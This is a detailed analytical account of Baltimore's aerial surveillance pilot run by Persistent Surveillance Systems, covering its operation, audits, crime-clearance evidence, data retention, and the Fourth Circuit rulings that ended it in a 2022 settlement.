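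They argued that the existing system served them badly. Baltimore had 346 murders in 2017, the police solved few of them, and witnesses kept quiet for fear of being killed. Many residents also distrusted the police. Jones described seeing officers take money and beat a man with sticks, and several people at the meetings dismissed body cameras because officers could switch them off, which they could not do with a plane. Aaron, a young man who cared much less about privacy than about safety, told McNutt's staff, "I want to see my friend tomorrow." Axios' *Baltimore wrestles with aerial surveillance* (2019) also reported that people whose lives had been upended by murder were among those pressing for the flights.

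It is unclear how many residents agreed. A poll commissioned by a prominent pastor found 73 percent in favor, with higher support among Black women, but critics called the question leading. PSS ran the meetings and gave Snyder recordings of only four. Snyder warns that McNutt controlled the conversation. McNutt tended to answer privacy questions by pointing out that a person was only one pixel. When Jones asked whether the linked street cameras could read a license plate, McNutt said they usually couldn't, then turned to how the images might clear innocent people.

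Opponents doubted that the plane would be used to watch the police. Out for Justice, which works with former prisoners, asked why anyone should trust that promise when the police would hold the data. Lester Spence, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, observed that residents would have to file a request to see what officers could look up themselves. This seems to me the weak point in the campaigners' case, because whoever pays for the flights can change the terms of access, and the police had already shown in 2016 that they could decide who found out about the flights.

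In 2019 McNutt offered a much larger program than the 2016 trial. A donor he did not name would pay about $2.2 million a year for three years, enough for three planes, extra police officers, outside oversight and an evaluation by the University of Baltimore. McNutt said the planes would cover areas with 80 to 90 percent of the city's murders and shootings, and predicted 60 to 100 fewer murders a year. He had little evidence for that number. He expected two-thirds of the reduction in crime to come from deterrence. The 2016 flights could not have tested this because, as he wrote, nobody can be deterred by a program they don't know exists. David Johnson of the Baltimore Black Think Tank doubted that the program would deter anyone, and pointed to an intersection that already had 33 cameras.

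In the same emails, McNutt called the failure to notify the public in 2016 "a major mistake". In August 2019 the new police commissioner, Michael Harrison, agreed to hear the proposal, and that December he announced a second trial, before any flights began.

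## 2020: how the Baltimore pilot ran and what evaluators found

Baltimore police introduced the second trial publicly, planning a series of community meetings about the AIR program. They held one on March 11, 2020, before the pandemic forced them to move the rest to Facebook. On April 1 the Board of Estimates, a five-member body that approves city contracts, voted for the agreement with PSS. The initial funding request was $3,690,667, according to the Fourth Circuit. For a six-month trial, that worked out to more than three times the yearly rate McNutt had quoted in 2019. The money came from Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of Laura and John Arnold, who had also paid for the 2016 flights.

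Arnold Ventures paid PSS directly, so the contract needed only the board's approval. The Policing Project points out that if the money had gone through the police, the city council would have had to pass an appropriation. Even then, the council could only have approved or rejected it. It could not have attached conditions, such as a limit on how long the police kept images, because the state of Maryland had controlled Baltimore's police since 1860. In 2019 the state's House of Delegates voted 137 to 0 to return control to the city, but the bill died in the Senate.

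*Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Project* (2020), a summary from the University of Baltimore's Schaefer Center, describes the pilot's aims. The organizers wanted to know whether the planes affected crime rates and clearance rates (the share of crimes that police solve), whether they deterred offenders, and whether residents supported them. PSS could help only with murders and attempted murders, shootings with injuries, armed robberies and carjackings, which the contract called target crimes.

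### Two planes instead of three

The plan called for three planes, each flying at least 40 hours a week. Police expected them to cover roughly 90 percent of the city for about 12 hours a day. PSS drew up four orbits that together covered the locations of 92 percent of the previous year's murders.

PSS flew far less than planned. It started with one plane, added a second in late June and never used a third. In the first five months, 99 percent of flights followed the eastern and western orbits, and PSS flew the northern one only twice. By the end of October the planes had recorded 1,916.6 hours, about 61 percent of the minimum for three planes. Early in the pilot PSS increased the area each image covered from 32 square miles, about 40 percent of Baltimore's land, to 45 square miles. With the same cameras, the average width of ground covered by a pixel would have increased from 0.66 to 0.78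 meters.

The shortage of planes also changed who was under the cameras. The eastern and western orbits centered on mostly Black neighborhoods, while the northern one included wealthy areas such as Roland Park. PSS said that widening the orbits removed any racial disparity, but the auditors could not confirm this because the wider images took in more Black areas as well as more white ones. The city also had street cameras in 11 of its 15 majority-Black ZIP codes but in only three majority-white ones.

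### From a request to a briefing

PSS could start work on a case only when a detective requested it, although it wanted to begin as soon as an emergency call came in. Analysts had to give the detective a first briefing within 18 hours, with the aerial images, the tracks and the places they led to. A full report, due within 72 hours, added pictures from street cameras, ground-level views of the places where people had stopped, and a written account. Analysts labeled each track as a suspect, an associate, a possible witness, not involved or undetermined, based partly on behavior such as running from the scene or driving the wrong way down a one-way street.

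The contract allowed PSS to connect its software to four police systems. The dispatch system supplied the time and address of emergency calls, and ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, could do the same for shots that nobody reported. Analysts could start from that time and place, then use the city's street cameras and license plate readers to help identify whoever they were following.

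PSS analysts could open the street camera footage directly, though they could not pan or zoom. They had no direct access to the plate readers, so they told a detective when a tracked car had passed one, and the detective looked up the plate. Detectives could also find a known plate in the database and tell PSS where and when to start tracking the car, so tracking did not have to begin at a crime scene.

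The contract planned for 15 to 25 analysts working two shifts a day, seven days a week. Over the pilot, analysts helped with about 200 cases, or fewer than eight a week, and the auditors saw no evidence that PSS ever lacked the staff to do what police asked. Tracking by hand was slow, but police requested so little of it that the slowness hardly limited them.

### Which limits came from policy

Many of the program's limits were choices that the police or PSS could have reversed.

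| Limit | Who set it | What the equipment allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Flights in daylight only | Police and PSS, in the contract | The cameras could follow people by the city's ambient light, and PSS had earlier tracked cars by their headlights |
| One pixel per person | The contract, plus a minimum image area in PSS's software | More detail, over a smaller area |
| No live tracking | The contract, with an exception for emergencies | Images reached analysts in three to five seconds |
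| Target crimes only | The contract, though the police commissioner could approve others | Anything visible from the air |
| Four days per tracking request | PSS | Longer tracking, through repeated requests |
| Deletion after 45 days | The contract | Indefinite storage |

The contract allowed PSS to provide real-time surveillance in an emergency if the commissioner asked in writing. But in April 2020 a federal district judge wrote, in an opinion available on FindLaw, that PSS "cannot provide real-time surveillance". PSS had come close to live tracking in 2016, though in 2020 the shortest delay the auditors knew of was a few hours.

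The police could not waive the limits set by weather, buildings and trees, or by the cameras' fixed number of pixels.

### Tracking away from the crime scene

The Policing Project's audit, published in November 2020, is the most detailed account of how the program worked. The pandemic kept the auditors from visiting Baltimore, so they relied on documents, interviews and regular video calls. The audit cost $80,000, and 1619 Education reports that Arnold Ventures paid for it. Arnold Ventures was also funding the program, but its money doesn't seem to have softened the findings, which were embarrassing for the program.

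The auditors concluded that police and PSS had mostly followed the contract, with one exception. Police had told the public and the courts that PSS would track people to and from crime scenes. But PSS had no aerial images of crimes that happened at night, so analysts could not track anyone from those scenes. With their lawyers' approval, police began sending "supplemental requests", which asked analysts to start from another location or a known vehicle.

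In one such case, PSS watched the home of a suspect's mother over two days and tracked the people who came and went. In another, analysts followed a vehicle on July 17, 18 and 22 and listed 11 places where it had stopped, with times. PSS had no images from July 19 to 21, so the analysts used plate readers and street cameras to confirm that they had the right vehicle. They also noted that a woman was driving it on the last day. Police lawyers admitted in a December court filing that PSS had tracked the vehicle on several days, but called these short-term tracks.

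This change makes the surveillance harder to audit. If a track has to start at a crime scene, anyone can check afterward whether a crime happened there. An auditor has no similar way to check a decision to watch a suspect's mother's house, which rests on a detective's judgment about whom to follow and for how long. However, all the supplemental requests the auditors knew of concerned target crimes. The police also considered asking PSS to find people with outstanding warrants for those crimes, but decided that the contract did not allow it.

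Outside checks were weak during this period. The contract called for an independent auditor, separate from the Policing Project, to monitor compliance, but nobody had secured the money when flights began, so the auditor did not start work until July. PSS's own compliance officer reviewed who had opened which images and attributed the irregularities to software faults, defective keycards and outdated procedures. In practice, PSS could open the aerial images whenever it wished, and only the contract forbade this.

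The Pulitzer Center reported that the cameras also recorded Black Lives Matter marches that summer. The auditors found no evidence that police had used the program to target protesters. PSS had told residents that defense lawyers could use the images and that the images could help investigate police misconduct. The auditors found that by November no defense lawyer had asked for images from the 2020 flights, and nobody appeared to have used them to investigate misconduct.

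The Policing Project argued that an elected body should decide whether a city has such a program. It took no position itself, but proposed 14 rules for any city that went ahead. It thought a sworn statement from the investigating officer might be enough for tracking from a crime scene, limited to perhaps three hours before and after the crime. For other tracking, police might need a court order and probable cause to believe that the person or vehicle had been involved in a crime. Images kept for one case would go onto a separate server, and police would need a court order to use them in another case.

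### Why the images outlasted 45 days

As in 2016, the police had promised to delete images after 45 days unless an investigation needed them. The auditors found that PSS was instead keeping a substantial majority of the images indefinitely.

PSS deleted nothing in the first three months. Many detectives were unfamiliar with the program, and PSS had received no request for about half of the target crimes. On July 20 the police told PSS to suspend deletion so that detectives could catch up, and the suspension lasted until the end of August. Even after that, whenever PSS found relevant images for a request, it kept everything its planes had recorded that day. This was partly because its software could not reliably save only part of an image, and partly because PSS thought the rest might later help a prosecutor or a defendant.

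A rule like this preserves most of the record even if few crimes produce evidence. The Baltimore Police Department's *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* counted 107 cases with aerial evidence in the 112 days to August 20, or about 0.96 a day. If these cases fell on random days, the share of days with at least one would be

1 − *e*^(−0.96) ≈ 0.62.

PSS would keep images from about 62 percent of days, showing the movements of everyone who had been outdoors in view of the cameras. Nothing prevented police from using images kept for one case in another.

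Older images would have been harder to link to names, because the city automatically deleted street camera footage after 28 days unless it was evidence. But the police kept plate-reader records for 18 months, so a detective looking back in 2021 at a day in May 2020 could still have identified many drivers.

### Did police solve more crimes?

Most target crimes happened outside the planes' coverage. There were 778 between May 1 and July 31, according to the Daily Herald. Planes were flying during 181 of these, and 96 happened inside the area they were photographing. Analysts examined images for 81 crimes, and police had provisionally closed 17 of those (21 percent) with an arrest. Police had provisionally closed 16 percent of the other 697 crimes with an arrest.

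By August 20 the police had closed 26 of the 107 cases with aerial evidence (24 percent) and 156 of the 874 without it (18 percent). These numbers are too small to show much, since a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the images made no difference. If only arrests are counted, the gap shrinks to 18 percent against 14, and chance would produce one like it about a third of the time. PSS representatives told a public meeting that the program had raised closure rates by "two to three times", but by the police's count the rate with aerial evidence was about 1.4 times the rate without it.

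The most careful estimate is in RAND's *Evaluating Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Program*, an interim report from January 2021. Andrew Morral and colleagues excluded crimes that police had solved within a day, because many arrests in Baltimore happen at the scene or soon afterward and don't require aerial evidence. Among the remaining cases, they compared those with aerial evidence to similar ones without it. The clearance rate was seven percentage points higher with aerial evidence, a statistically significant difference. RAND estimated that the program may have helped solve 11 additional crimes.

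The program supplied evidence in only 10 percent of target crimes. If crime continued at the pace of the first 16 weeks, there were about 1,600 target crimes during the pilot, so solving 11 more would raise the overall clearance rate by only about 0.7 percentage points. If Arnold Ventures paid the full amount requested, each additional solved crime cost about $335,000. This may overstate the cost per solved crime in a mature program, because three planes and night flights would have captured more crimes while much of the program's cost would probably have stayed the same.

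Even the estimate of 11 could be too high. The planes recorded only in daylight and reasonable weather, so crimes with aerial evidence were probably more likely to have happened in those conditions, when witnesses and street cameras also see more. Researchers can match cases only on characteristics that police have recorded. Detectives may also have been quicker to request images in cases they already thought they could solve, although department policy required a request in every target crime. RAND pointed out that work on cases with aerial evidence could have taken detectives away from other cases, or freed up time for those cases. Comparing the two groups can't measure either effect.

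### What six months can show about crime

The flights lasted long enough to test the equipment and find out whether police would keep to the rules, but they could not show much about whether the planes reduced crime. Baltimore had more than 300 homicides in each of the previous three years, according to Gov1's *Baltimore Police releases report on aerial surveillance test* (2020). That is about 150 every six months. Chance alone typically changes a count of that size by about 12 (the square root of 150), and the difference between two such counts by about 17. A drop of fewer than 35 murders between two six-month periods could therefore easily be luck. McNutt had predicted 60 to 100 fewer murders a year, or 30 to 50 in six months, so the trial could have missed an effect at the low end of his forecast. Murder totals vary by chance even more than this calculation suggests, because one shooting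 often leads to another.

The year 2020 was also an unusually bad time to test anything that might affect crime. The pandemic changed how many people were on the street, protests followed the murder of George Floyd, and murders rose by almost 30 percent nationwide. Baltimore had 231 homicides by mid-September, a pace of about 330 for the year, which does not suggest a large deterrent effect. But supporters of the planes could reasonably argue that keeping murders roughly level was an achievement when they were rising elsewhere.

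Comparing day with night would not solve the problem, because offenders knew the planes flew only by day. If ten robberies moved from the afternoon to the evening, daytime robberies would fall by ten and nighttime ones would rise by ten, creating an apparent gap of 20 even though the citywide total had not changed. RAND planned to analyze crime across the whole city, including any such shift, and expected to publish its full assessment in April 2022. It does not appear to have published it.

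### What residents thought

The Schaefer Center surveyed 844 residents by phone and online between June 2 and July 17, 2020. About half supported the program, according to the University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation*. The researchers drew extra respondents from poor neighborhoods and high-crime ones, since people there had the most at stake.

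The response rate was 5.2 percent. With 844 answers, random sampling error is about three percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for any difference in opinion between people who agree to a survey about police planes and those who decline. Even so, the result is probably closer to the truth than the 73 percent in the pastor's earlier poll, whose question critics had called leading.

Another reason for caution about the result is that the survey ended four months before the audit came out, so respondents could not have known about the supplemental requests or that PSS was keeping most of the images. Arnold Ventures also paid for the survey, as Wasileski, Ficenec and Nader (2020) acknowledge in the full report. The center later ran a second round, which Wasileski and colleagues cover in a 2021 report.

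The police received 63 complaints by September, 43 of them about the noise of the planes. Only 17 concerned the program itself.

### What the city kept

The last planes flew on October 31. Over two weeks the following January, police and PSS deleted most of the images, citing the audit and a wish to keep less data. For each case, they kept only imagery of the ground within a quarter mile of a track, from 15 minutes before the track's first point to 15 minutes after its last. This left 953,337 of the 6,683,312 images, covering 264.82 hours, which they reported as 14.2 percent of the total.

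Because PSS had cropped the images, considerably less than 14.2 percent of the original record survived. A five-mile track with a quarter-mile margin on each side covers about 2.7 square miles, roughly a twelfth of a 32-square-mile image, though cases with several tracks would have kept more. The cropping also undercuts one of PSS's stated reasons for keeping whole days of images, since PSS evidently found a way to save parts of them within about two months of the audit.

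The retained images cover an average of about 80 minutes per case, or 50 without the added margins. Some cases probably overlapped, so the true average may be a little higher. These figures support the auditors' view that PSS often followed people only briefly, and suggest that tracking over several days was uncommon.

Deleting images protected the privacy of people police had never investigated, but someone accused later might have needed those images for a defense.

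On February 3, 2021, the Board of Estimates ended the contract. *Baltimore grounds ‘spy plane’ programme* (Wray, 2021) reports that the police had no plan to renew the program. But about 150 of the 200 investigations were still open, and the briefings for all of them were in the police department's evidence system. PSS agreed to keep the remaining images until they were no longer needed for trials and appeals. Police could therefore still use what the planes had recorded, so the lawsuit against the program continued after the contract ended.

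## 2020–2021: the court rulings on the Baltimore program

On April 9, 2020, eight days after the Board of Estimates approved the contract and before the flights began, Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a Baltimore think tank that campaigns for Black residents, sued the police department and its commissioner. Two community organizers, Erricka Bridgeford and Kevin James, joined the suit, and the ACLU represented all three. Bridgeford made a point of visiting shooting scenes soon after the shootings, so analysts tracing people from those scenes were unusually likely to come across her.

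The main argument rested on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches". Since Katz v. United States (1967), the Supreme Court has treated government conduct as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society regards as reasonable. To carry out a search, police generally need a warrant, which requires persuading a judge beforehand that they have probable cause. If their conduct is not a search, the amendment does not restrict it, however weak their reasons.

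### Following one car, then everybody's phone

In United States v. Knotts (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used the signal to follow the car carrying it. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because the driver had shown the route to anyone on the road who looked. The defense warned that the same reasoning would let police watch any citizen around the clock. The justices answered that if "dragnet type law enforcement practices" ever arose, different principles might apply.

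The Court was just as permissive about aircraft. In Dow Chemical Co. v. United States (1986), it allowed federal environmental inspectors to photograph a chemical plant from as low as 1,200 feet, with a mapping camera that could pick out objects half an inch across. In California v. Ciraolo, decided the same day, it found no search where police had spotted marijuana in a fenced back yard from a plane at 1,000 feet. It reached the same conclusion in Florida v. Riley (1989), where police had looked into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet. In these cases the aircraft flew in airspace open to the public, and the observations revealed no intimate details of life inside a home. But each case concerned a single property that officials had chosen in advance.

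GPS made it cheap to watch one person for weeks. In United States v. Maynard (2010), investigators had attached a tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. The federal appeals court in Washington held that this was a search, even though every trip had taken place on public roads. The judges reasoned that no stranger sees all of somebody's trips over a month, and that the trips together reveal far more than each does alone. For example, an observer learns little from a woman's visit to a gynecologist, but a good deal more if she goes to a baby supply store a few weeks later. This is the mosaic theory, the view that many observations, each lawful alone, can together amount to a search.

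The Supreme Court took up the same case as United States v. Jones (2012) and decided it on the narrower ground that attaching the device to the car was a trespass. But five justices, in two separate opinions, agreed that tracking a car for so long intrudes on privacy. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, argued that before computers, police could hardly ever afford to follow someone for weeks, so people reasonably assumed that they did not. On this view, the law protects people from long-term tracking once technology makes it cheap, as the cost of labor did before.

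In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the FBI had conducted a Fourth Amendment search when it obtained 127 days of phone location records for a man suspected of several robberies. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that the records let police retrace a person's past movements, and that because phone companies log all their customers, police did not have to know in advance whom they would want to follow. He described the ruling as narrow and wrote that it did not call security cameras into question.

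| Case | What police used | Precision | Period | Whom it recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knotts (1983) | Radio beeper, with officers following | Officers had to stay within range | One trip | One car |
| Jones (2012) | GPS tracker | 50 to 100 feet | 28 days | One car |
| Carpenter (2018) | Phone company records | A wedge of one-eighth to four square miles | 127 days, about 101 points a day | Every customer |
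| Baltimore (2020) | Aerial images, one a second | About a meter | Daylight hours, for at least 45 days | Everyone outdoors and in view |

The legal scholar Orin Kerr pointed out in a 2012 law review article that the mosaic theory sets no clear point at which a series of lawful observations becomes a search, so an officer in the middle of an investigation cannot tell which day's tracking will cross the line. Alito was sure only that four weeks was too long. In Carpenter, the Court held that obtaining seven days of phone records was a search and declined to decide about shorter periods. Baltimore's planes recorded for up to 12 hours at a stretch, and the police insisted that PSS would follow people only for hours, so the case raised the question the Court had left open.

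### April 24, 2020: Judge Bennett lets the planes fly

The plaintiffs asked Judge Richard Bennett of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the program while the case went on. To get one, they had to show that they would probably win the case, that they would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that fairness and the public interest favored it. Bennett had about two weeks to decide, and the police agreed not to fly until he ruled. He heard the arguments by telephone on April 21, 2020.

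Bennett agreed with the plaintiffs on two preliminary points. The city's lawyers conceded that PSS would be doing the police's work, so he treated the company's actions as the department's own. This ruled out the argument that a private contractor may do what the Constitution forbids an officer to do. He also held that the plaintiffs could sue as soon as the planes recorded them, even if nobody ever looked at the images. The city had argued that they had no complaint until somebody did.

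He still thought they would lose. Courts had allowed police to pick out marijuana plants from a few hundred feet, so he saw no reason to forbid images that showed people only as anonymous dots. He also compared the plane to pole cameras, which police mount on a utility pole or similar spot to watch one place and which, unlike the plane, could show faces. Federal appeals courts had allowed police to film a farm for ten weeks and a house for eight months without a warrant, though another had ruled against a camera that looked over a ten-foot fence.

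Carpenter did not apply, in his view, because the planes flew only in daylight and good weather, and the gaps would prevent anyone from following a person over several days. The tracking was also slow. McNutt had told the court that an analyst needed about an hour to trace two hours of a vehicle's movements, while the company's other estimate was at least two hours of work for each hour traced. Even at the faster rate, tracking took far longer than the "click of a button" access to phone records that had worried the Supreme Court.

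The comparison with flyovers and pole cameras concerned the detail in a single picture. The plaintiffs objected to a stored record of everyone's movements, not to any one picture, and police can learn much more about movements from blurred images of a city taken every second than from a sharp image of one greenhouse. Bennett's contrast with phones was also weaker than it looked. He wrote that a phone relays its location "several times a minute", but the records in Carpenter averaged 101 points a day, or about one every 14 minutes.

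The plaintiffs argued that police could identify the people who appeared as dots by combining the images with street cameras and license plate readers, which the contract expressly planned for. Bennett replied that this argument treated separate investigative steps as one search. The plaintiffs also warned that PSS was advertising a more capable camera, the NightHawk II. Bennett refused to base an injunction on "projections of future technological developments". That decision was reasonable for a six-month contract that named its equipment, although the Supreme Court has told judges to take account of systems already in development.

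The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland said the dispute over how much the images would reveal had to wait for discovery, when each side hands over its evidence. Yet Judge Bennett relied on the police account of the program's limits, much of it from a sworn statement by McNutt, to conclude that the plaintiffs would probably fail.

### November 5, 2020: the panel agrees

The plaintiffs appealed the same day and asked the Fourth Circuit to expedite the case. The court shortened the timetable for written briefs but in July refused to move up the hearing, a step the police had also opposed. Even with the shorter timetable, the appeal took longer than the whole program. Three judges heard the case on September 10 and ruled on November 5, five days after the last flight.

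Judge Harvie Wilkinson, joined by Judge Paul Niemeyer, upheld Bennett's decision. He described the flights as short-term surveillance of public movements and found them reasonable when weighed against the city's murder rate. The Associated Press (2020) quoted him as saying that residents had a strong interest in the program "not being strangled in its infancy", though the flights had just ended. The plaintiffs had also claimed that constant monitoring violated their First Amendment right to associate with others. According to South Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2020), the panel rejected this claim because they had not alleged interference with intimate relationships or with groups formed for expression, the two kinds of association the amendment protects.

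Chief Judge Roger Gregory dissented. Baltimore Brew's *Appeals court rules Baltimore spy plane does not violate privacy rights* (2020) quotes his complaint that the majority relied on "a fundamentally warped understanding of the facts". In his view, it accepted the police's promises about the program and ignored evidence against them.

Two weeks later the ACLU (2020) asked the full court to rehear the case, warning that the panel's ruling allowed any police department to start a similar program. The Policing Project (2020), which had just published its audit of the program, then told the court that both Bennett and the panel had relied on facts that differed too much from how the program worked. This supported Gregory's complaint, though the Policing Project formally took neither side. In December the court agreed to rehear the case, and 15 judges heard it on March 8, 2021.

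### June 24, 2021: the full court reverses

The full Fourth Circuit ruled for the plaintiffs by eight votes to seven, and this time Gregory wrote for the majority. The court reasoned that police could identify the people who appeared as dots in the images, that gaps in the coverage did not make the program constitutional, and that a search occurred when police accessed the data.

Gregory reasoned that analysts could work out who the dots were because most people start and end the day at home and follow much the same route in between. If analysts trace someone from a shooting to a house, and the person is still inside when the plane lands at dusk, they can follow whoever comes out the next morning and use clues from other sources to decide whether it is the same person. If they lose a car, they can use a plate reader to find it again. The plaintiffs had also submitted a study of phone records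 in which a few location points were enough to single out most people. Bennett had dismissed it because it was about phones, but Gregory thought the source of the points made no difference. He also thought a detective would do much better than a researcher with random points, because an investigation has already narrowed down who the person could be.

The gaps in the aerial tracking mattered little because the evidence in the earlier cases had gaps as well. The tracker in Jones recorded one car's journeys but not where its owner went on foot. The phone records in Carpenter could only place a person within a large neighborhood. Aerial images are more precise than either, and people move around mostly during the day. Gregory admitted that tracks were often "shorter snippets of several hours or less", but he gave more weight to the police having 45 days or more of such snippets to choose from.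 He compared this to fitting an ankle monitor on everybody in the city.

Gregory followed Carpenter closely in deciding when the search happened. Police in that case had also needed other information to turn phone records into an account of a man's movements, but the Supreme Court still held that the search happened when they obtained the records. The Baltimore police therefore searched people when they accessed the aerial data, even though they had more work to do afterward. This answered Bennett's objection about lumping steps together. Detectives can still look at street cameras and plate records as before, but they need a warrant for the aerial record because it makes the deductions possible.

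The city's lawyer had told the judges that the case was "about as far from Carpenter as you're ever going to get", because in Carpenter the FBI had already known whom it was investigating. Gregory thought this difference made Baltimore's program worse. In Carpenter, phone companies had collected the records for their own purposes, and the government had asked for one man's. In Baltimore, the government collected the data itself and could get the few tracks it wanted only by recording everyone.

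Gregory's reasoning is stronger on identifying people and on gaps in the tracks than on how long the tracking lasted. If opening the record is a search because of everything it could reveal, then it is a search even when a detective wants only the ten minutes before a shooting. Gregory never set a minimum period. This avoids the difficulty Kerr described, because an officer no longer has to guess when a series of lawful observations becomes unlawful. But it does so by applying the mosaic theory to the whole archive police hold, rather than to the track they assemble from it. Carpenter supports this only in part, because the FBI in that case had actually obtained months of one man's movements.

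### Judge Wilkinson's dissent

Wilkinson wrote the main dissent, and parts of it are hard to rebut. The eight-to-seven vote is a slightly misleading measure of the disagreement, because all seven dissenters thought the court should not have decided the appeal, but only five joined the part of the dissent that found the program constitutional. Judge Albert Diaz called the constitutional question close and did not resolve it, and Judge Allison Rushing did not join that part either.

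Wilkinson argued that the appeal was moot, because a federal court can decide only live disputes. By 2021 the planes had stopped, the contract was over, PSS had deleted most of its images, and the new mayor opposed the program. Wilkinson saw no sign that the flights had been stopped to avoid a ruling, because voters and elected officials had ended them. He added that the majority's order would achieve nothing, since Gregory himself said it would not require the police to destroy the data or prevent them from passing it to prosecutors and defense lawyers.

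Gregory answered that the plaintiffs had asked the court to stop the police from accessing the images as well as from flying. The police still had reports on about 150 open cases, and the plaintiffs might appear in the images. Under the law, it was enough that a court could still give some effective relief, however small. This reply is adequate but weakly supported, since nobody had shown that any of the three plaintiffs appeared in the remaining images.

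The city's lawyer had told the judges that the program would not restart "under this Mayor", but no law prevented the next mayor from restarting it. Gregory noted that Commissioner Harrison had publicly said he was skeptical of the planes two months before announcing their return. Wilkinson thought a revival was very unlikely and expected any new program to differ enough to need its own lawsuit. He may have been right on both points, but the argument for deciding the case anyway was that the next program might also end before a court could rule on it.

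Later events count against Wilkinson's claim that the ruling gave no relief. When the case went back to Bennett, he barred the police from giving aerial data to prosecutors except for prosecutions that already existed on June 24, 2021. Open investigations that had not led to charges by then could no longer use the data, unless the police had already handed it over.

**The record was too thin.** Bennett had fewer than a hundred pages of evidence, gathered in a few weeks. Appeals courts normally defer to a trial judge on facts, especially when the judge has refused an injunction. Wilkinson accused the majority of replacing Bennett's findings with its own common sense. "Facts in our profession are rocks, and the majority rules on sand," he wrote. A trial would have established how long PSS actually tracked people and whether police followed their rules.

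The majority argued that the evidence Bennett already had, including the contract and the descriptions of PSS's software, proved what the system could do. In a footnote, Gregory mentioned the two cases in which the audit had found tracking over several days, but said he was not relying on them. Those cases show that Gregory was right about what the system could do and that Bennett's finding about tracking over several days was wrong. They do not show how often such tracking worked or how often analysts followed the wrong person, which a trial might have revealed. Wilkinson therefore had a good procedural argument for sending the case back, but a poor one for deferring to Bennett's findings.

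Wilkinson argued that the tracks were short, relying on Knotts and on the distinction in Jones between long and short surveillance. Bennett had found that the planes could follow a person for at most 12 hours, and only outdoors. An analyst who saw someone enter a building could not tell whether the same person came out. Phone records, by contrast, cover every day and night and take almost no work to search. Wilkinson argued that if tracking a few hours of movement on public streets counts as a search, the majority had turned a ruling the Supreme Court called narrow into a ban on all warrantless tracking.

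That overstates the result. Gregory expressly left police free to tail a suspect for a time or use security cameras, but he objected to a stored record of the whole city. Still, Wilkinson is right that the opinion gives courts no guidance on a smaller archive, such as one plane's footage from one afternoon. His argument about the labor that tracking requires, which Bennett had also made, holds only as long as people do the tracking by hand.

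Wilkinson also compared the flights to drunk-driving checkpoints, where police stop every driver without suspecting any of them. The Supreme Court approved these in Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz (1990), and he thought murder was at least as urgent as drunk driving. The majority did not address the comparison. It could have answered with Indianapolis v. Edmond (2000), in which the Supreme Court rejected drug checkpoints because their main purpose was ordinary crime control, as it was in Baltimore. Wilkinson's side could have cited Illinois v. Lidster (2004), in which the Court let police briefly stop drivers to look for witnesses to a particular fatal accident. But those stops lasted seconds and concerned one known crime, while the planes recorded everyone in case a crime occurred.

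Wilkinson devoted the most space to arguing that the city was entitled to experiment. Baltimore had 348 murders in 2019 and 335 in 2020, and police cleared only 32 percent of its homicides in 2019. The department had announced the trial, limited it to six months and hired outside evaluators. Maryland's governor, the Greater Baltimore Committee of business and civic leaders, and a convention of more than 100 churches supported the trial. Wilkinson quoted Alito's remark in Jones that a legislature is well placed "to balance privacy and public safety in a comprehensive way". He argued that Baltimore's residents should decide whether the planes were the right answer, and did not claim to know himself. He predicted that cities denied this option would turn to more intrusive ones, such as Chicago's network of at least 35,000 street cameras, which police can pan, zoom and watch live.

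But no legislature had struck the balance Alito described, since the city council never voted on the program. Gregory also noted that the police had given the board, and then the courts, the 45-day deletion promise that they did not keep. Residents cannot judge an experiment fairly if the people running it describe it wrongly. As for Chicago, Baltimore already had street cameras, helicopters and facial recognition software, and the program was designed to work with them, so the city was not choosing between planes and cameras.

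In a separate opinion, Gregory objected to Wilkinson's claim to speak for the city's poorest neighborhoods. Black residents disagreed about the planes, he wrote, and a court should not choose who represented them. Judge James Wynn added that in 2016 the Justice Department had found reasonable cause to believe that Baltimore's police engaged in a pattern of unconstitutional stops, searches and arrests. That finding matters to the argument for local discretion because the same department would have exercised that discretion.

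Wilkinson could fairly point out that an election and a vote of the board had ended the program months before the judges ruled.

### What the ruling settled

The eight judges' decision was preliminary. They held that the plaintiffs would probably win, which was enough for an injunction, and sent the case back to the district court. Their reading of the Fourth Amendment binds only the federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. Maryland's state courts, which try most of Baltimore's murders and robberies, can interpret the Constitution for themselves, subject to the Supreme Court's rulings. Because the suit was civil, the ruling didn't exclude evidence from any criminal case, and each defendant would have had to ask for that separately.

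The majority was also unclear about whether police could collect the footage without a warrant. It formally held that "accessing" the data is a search, which would seem not to restrict the flights themselves. But in the same sentence it called the program's "warrantless operation" unconstitutional, and it ended the opinion by comparing the flights to a general search, the kind of open-ended rummaging through homes that led Americans to adopt the Fourth Amendment. A judge who took that comparison seriously might well refuse to allow the flights at all, since no warrant names everyone in a city.

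Niemeyer, in a short separate dissent, had called the ruling a supreme example of judicial overreach and hinted that the Supreme Court should correct it. After the Fourth Circuit returned the case, the police department said it was still considering an appeal to the Supreme Court, but the November 22, 2021 deadline passed without one. The city had probably lost interest in defending a program that its mayor opposed.

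A week later Bennett issued the injunction he had refused 19 months earlier. The District Court's *Memorandum Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2021) barred the police and PSS from operating the AIR program at all. It also barred them from opening the data, except that defense lawyers could request images and police could share existing reports in prosecutions already under way. The police formally opposed the injunction to keep their right to appeal, but accepted that its terms matched the ruling.

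### How the case ended

The parties settled in January 2022, before trial. The settlement, attached to the ACLU's *Joint Motion for Entry of Agreed Orders of Expungement and Dismissal* (2022), commits the police department and its future commissioners not to resume the AIR program. The city paid $99,000 toward the plaintiffs' legal fees and admitted no liability. If the plaintiffs suspect a violation, they must first give the department 30 days to correct it. After that they can demand records or return to the federal court, which kept the power to enforce the agreement. The settlement supplies part of what the majority had found missing, since a new mayor who wanted the planes back would now face a legal barrier.

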